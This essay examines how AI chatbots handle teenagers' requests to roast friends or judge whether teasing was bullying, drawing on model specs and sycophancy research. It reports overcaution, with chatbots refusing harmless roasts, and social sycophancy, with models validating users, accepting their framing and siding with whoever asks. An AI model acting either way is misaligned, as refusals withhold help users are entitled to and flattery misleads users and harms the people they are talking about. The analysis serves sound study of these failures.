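The general rules offer more guidance on jokes. Under the December 2025 Model Spec, as copied on CSDN, a Chinese site for software developers, a user's request can implicitly override some defaults. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has accepted some swearing. By the same reasoning, someone who asks for a roast has accepted rudeness. However, Leo can waive politeness only for himself, and the roast is about Sam.

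OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the rules around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. ChatGPT could therefore warn Leo that Sam might hate the joke and let Leo decide. But the email example is about the sender's own regret, and a bad joke mostly hurts somebody else. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A roast between friends would be a useful difficult case to add to the spec.

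Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids people to use its AI to generate content that facilitates harassment, bullying or insulting others. Taken literally, the ban on insults would cover a roast that Sam had asked for. Google's guidelines for its chatbot, Gemini, warn that Google can't always prevent answers that break the rules. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Gemini with Teen Protections* judged the teenage version to be essentially the adult one with extra filters, and found no difference between its answers to younger and older teenagers. A 13-year-old may need more help than a 17-year-old to see how a joke could go wrong.

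Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, has barred under-18s from open-ended chats with them since 25 November 2025, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. Fortune (2025) describes the ban as a dramatic change of policy. The ban removes the risk that a character will coach a teenager in cruelty, but also any chance that one will give useful advice. Fortune also mentions internal guidelines for Meta's chatbot, obtained by Reuters, but the parts it reports concern romantic conversations with children, not ridicule.

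Chatbots also don't always follow their written rules. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teenage version launched. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made across several mental health conditions. The results show that a commitment to offline help can fail in practice, although the conversations weren't about teasing and so don't show how ChatGPT would treat Sam. Test accounts registered to adults also never switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13. If Leo gave a false birthday when he signed up, the rules for teenagers may never apply to him.

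### Agreeing with whoever is asking

A chatbot can follow every rule about harassment and still give bad advice by agreeing too readily. Much of the research on this problem, called sycophancy, looks at factual questions, such as when a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Cheng and colleagues with the first focused account of social sycophancy, in which a model goes too far to preserve the user's positive self-image.

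*ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how language models and people answered open-ended requests for advice. The table gives the averages, with invented examples of what Leo might read.

| Feature of the answer | Models | People | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings | 76% | 22% | "It makes sense that you feel awkward" |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% | "You could perhaps consider Sam's side" |
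| Suggests indirect action | 53% | 17% | "Give it time and see how things go" |
| Accepts the user's framing | 90% | 60% | Tips for handling a friend who "can't take a joke" |

A high score isn't always a fault. If Sam is upset, it is kind to acknowledge the feeling, and strangers who give advice online can be needlessly blunt. The last row is more worrying because models challenged the user's description of the situation in only 10% of their answers, compared with 40% for people. If Leo asks how to get Sam to lighten up, most models will accept that Sam is the one who needs to change.

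The models differed somewhat. Gemini accepted the user's framing least often, at 76%, and GPT-4o used indirect language in 98% of its answers. Larger models were no less sycophantic than smaller ones, so greater capability alone may not solve the problem. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and developers have had reason to reduce sycophancy since then. OpenAI withdrew an update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic.

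Other tests use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines how sycophancy emerges during training, uses 2,000 posts whose writers the forum blamed. It also uses 1,591 pairs, each made up of a post whose writer the forum cleared and a retelling from the other party's side. A model that supports both tellers is siding with whoever asks, which *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls moral sycophancy.

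The pairs resemble the case of Leo and Sam, who could each describe the same evening to the same chatbot. The chatbot could reasonably comfort Sam and also tell Leo that he probably meant no harm, because those answers concern different things, but it would be unreasonable for it to tell Sam that Leo had gone too far and tell Leo that he hadn't. Some difference between the verdicts may still be fair, since two people rarely report the same facts, and a forum's vote is only a rough guide to who was right.

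*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people who received advice from a sycophantic model were less willing to repair a conflict than those who received advice from a less agreeable one. The first group also trusted their model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic.

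One reason, according to an exploratory analysis, may be that the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The experiments measured people's intentions, and 14-year-olds might respond differently. Still, Leo doesn't see Sam's point of view, and an answer that leaves it out gives him no reason to apologise.

A teaser who wants reassurance is especially easy for a chatbot to satisfy. In the couples Kruger and colleagues studied, teasers gave more weight than their targets did to the fact that the teasing was meant as a joke. If Leo does the same, a chatbot that agrees with him supports his view with an apparently neutral opinion. Leo might post the answer in the group chat, where Sam would have to dispute it as well as Leo's own account.

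Knowing a user for longer may not help a chatbot. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that models are often more sycophantic when they have context from interactions with a user, in tests that included requests for personal advice. A month of Leo's conversations with a chatbot would mostly repeat his side of the friendship, whereas a moderator reading a month of the group chat would see both sides. Test results may also not carry over to the app Leo uses, because social sycophancy varies with how people access a model.

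### Leo asks for a roast

In the first invented conversation, Leo types "roast my friend Sam's new haircut for our group chat". The chatbot could refuse, write the joke at once, or ask a question first.

Refusing to roast a classmate keeps the chatbot from writing anything hurtful, but most people who make this request presumably want to make a friend laugh. Students who are refused can write their own joke or try another chatbot. The refusal gives them no reason to think about the classmate first, and they may learn only to leave the word "roast" out of their next request.

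There is little direct evidence on how often current chatbots refuse friendly requests like Leo's. OpenAI lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content as the areas for its new evaluations of under-18 safety. A model could score well on all five and still refuse most harmless jokes. OpenAI acknowledges that developers without clear definitions can end up filtering too broadly. The closest figures are the false-alarm rates in Wang and Song's tests of current models, but those tests measured how models classify text, and a model that wrongly flags a sentence might still agree to write a joke. Researchers could measure needless refusals by asking groups of friends to approve a set of roasts about themselves and then requesting similar ones from each chatbot.

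Suppose the chatbot instead asks whether Sam jokes about the haircut or if there is something better to joke about. Leo replies that Sam is always moaning about losing at football games. The chatbot writes, "Sam's goalkeeper has put in a transfer request." Leo gets a better joke about something Sam already laughs at.

The question works because a comedian would ask it too. Others could be just as useful, though Leo could get any of them wrong.

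| Question | An answer that should change the joke | A false answer that Leo might give |
|---|---|---|
| Does Sam tease you back? | "Not really" suggests that Leo does all the teasing | "All the time", when Sam did it once last term |
| Who will see it? | "Everyone in our year" means that Leo can't take it back | "Just us four", although Priya shares everything |
| Is it something Sam jokes about? | "No, Sam hates it" rules the subject out | "Yes", because Sam once typed "lol" |
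| Has Sam asked you to drop it? | "Once" is enough reason to change the subject | "No", because Leo thought Sam was joking |

Any of these false answers can be an honest mistake. A teenager who never noticed that his friend was upset will give a reassuring answer and believe it.

When a chatbot asks whether a friend teases the user back, a "no" changes its estimate of hostile intent more than a "yes" does. In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers who ask for a roast, 90 are friendly and 10 want to hurt someone. Asked this question, 81 of the friendly teenagers and 7 of the hostile ones say yes. The hostile share is therefore 8% (7 of 88) among those who say yes and 25% (3 of 12) among those who say no, compared with 10% of the whole group.

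If a chatbot asks whether a classmate enjoys being teased, a teenager's assurance that they do should change its response very little. The chatbot shouldn't write anything that would do serious harm if the assurance were false. If the teenager says the classmate loves jokes about a scar, the chatbot can still suggest a different subject. It should be even more cautious about making a realistic fake image of the classmate, because other students might believe it. An admission that the classmate dislikes the teasing is more useful. Teenagers who give one have told the truth even though it makes the chatbot less likely to grant their request, and they may be open to another idea.

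Some requests state the user's intention so clearly that the chatbot doesn't need to ask about it. If Leo asks for "something about Sam's skin that'll make Sam cry", the chatbot should decline to write it. It could still ask what happened between them. Leo may be furious because Sam humiliated him that morning, in which case he needs help with the quarrel.

### Sam asks whether it was bullying

In the second conversation, Sam pastes in the lawnmower joke and the "lol", and asks, "was this bullying or just a joke?" The two messages aren't enough to tell, and a confident answer either way could do harm. If the chatbot calls it a joke, Sam may conclude that nobody will take the problem seriously. If it calls Leo a bully and Leo meant well, Sam may end a friendship that an honest message could have saved.

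The chatbot could reply that a joke can hurt even when the person meant it kindly, and ask how this one felt and whether it keeps happening. Sam writes that it happens all the time and that Leo kept going after Sam asked him to stop. The chatbot can now answer that Leo should have stopped when Sam asked, whether people call it teasing or bullying. It could offer to help Sam write to Leo, mute him or choose an adult to talk to.

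Sam's account might also be wrong. A hurt teenager may remember three jokes as "all the time", or leave out a week of jokes about Leo's shoes. Someone could invent the story to get a verdict to post in the chat as proof. Perhaps more often, Sam will understate the hurt and write "it's whatever, I was just wondering" because admitting it is embarrassing. People don't usually ask whether something was bullying if it hasn't bothered them, so the chatbot should still tell Sam what to do if the jokes get worse.

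Conditional answers help with all of these errors. "If you asked him to stop and he kept going, that isn't okay" is true whether or not Leo kept going after being asked to stop. It is also hard to use against someone in a group chat, because it is clearly not a verdict on what happened.

The rules about referral leave the chatbot some judgement. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to encourage offline support, and Sam may well benefit from talking to someone who knows the school. But if the chatbot answers every complaint about a haircut joke with advice to tell a trusted adult, it will seem to ignore the question. It would be better to ask who Sam would feel comfortable telling and offer to help Sam word the first sentence. If Sam mentions being afraid to go to school, the chatbot should push harder for Sam to get an adult's help. If Sam mentions suicide, it should urge Sam to contact a crisis line or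 emergency services immediately.

### Leo asks whether it was only a joke

The third conversation begins after Sam has gone quiet. Leo writes, "made a joke about my mate's hair and now it's all weird, it was just banter right?" His question includes the answer he wants, and a sycophantic reply would assure him that he meant well and that some people are more sensitive than others.

A better reply would accept that Leo may have meant well, say that Sam could have been hurt anyway, and ask whether Sam had ever told him to stop. If Leo answers, "like once, ages ago, but with a laughing face", the chatbot could point out that people often add a laughing face to make a request sound less serious. It could then suggest that Leo stop mentioning Sam's hair and send Sam something like "sorry about the hair jokes, I'll stop".

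The chatbot could give the same advice if Leo had answered "no, never" because he forgot or wanted to look better. Leo loses almost nothing by dropping the jokes about the haircut if Sam didn't mind them, and dropping them helps if Sam did. Suggesting that Leo ask "are you upset?" would be less reliable, because a teenager who typed "lol" to end an awkward moment would probably reply "nah" for the same reason.

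The reply should also avoid lecturing Leo, which a model trained not to flatter teasers might do. If Leo made one mild joke and Sam replied by mocking his shoes, the awkwardness may have another cause. Treating Leo as a bully would then be unfair and might discourage him from asking again. By asking, he has shown some concern for Sam, and the chatbot can encourage that without telling him he did nothing wrong.

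### Is it intrusive to ask?

A teenager who wants a silly joke may reasonably object to questions about his friendships, since adults who swap insults don't have to justify them to software. If the chatbot asked Leo all four questions in the table, it would feel like an interrogation and go against OpenAI's commitment not to condescend to teenagers. Leo would also soon learn which answers get him a joke.

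The chatbot's questions can also intrude on privacy, including Sam's. To answer honestly, Leo might have to explain that Sam is touchy about hair because of an illness, which Sam never agreed to share with a technology company. The chatbot can ask whether a subject is off limits without asking why.

Those are good reasons to ask less, but they don't justify never asking. An unnecessary question takes Leo a few seconds to answer, while a bad joke could embarrass Sam in front of the whole year group, so fairly weak evidence is enough to justify one question. The chatbot should ask something whose answer could change the joke. If Leo wants a line about Sam's goalkeeper for three friends, the chatbot can write it without asking. It has a reason to ask what Sam would think if Leo wants to post a line about Sam's body to 180 people.

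The wording of the chatbot's question matters as well. By asking "Are you sure this isn't bullying?", the chatbot would accuse Leo of something he probably isn't doing. It can instead ask "What does Sam find funny?", which treats Leo as a friend who wants the joke to work. If he ignores the question and repeats his request, the chatbot can write something mild enough that the answer wouldn't have mattered.
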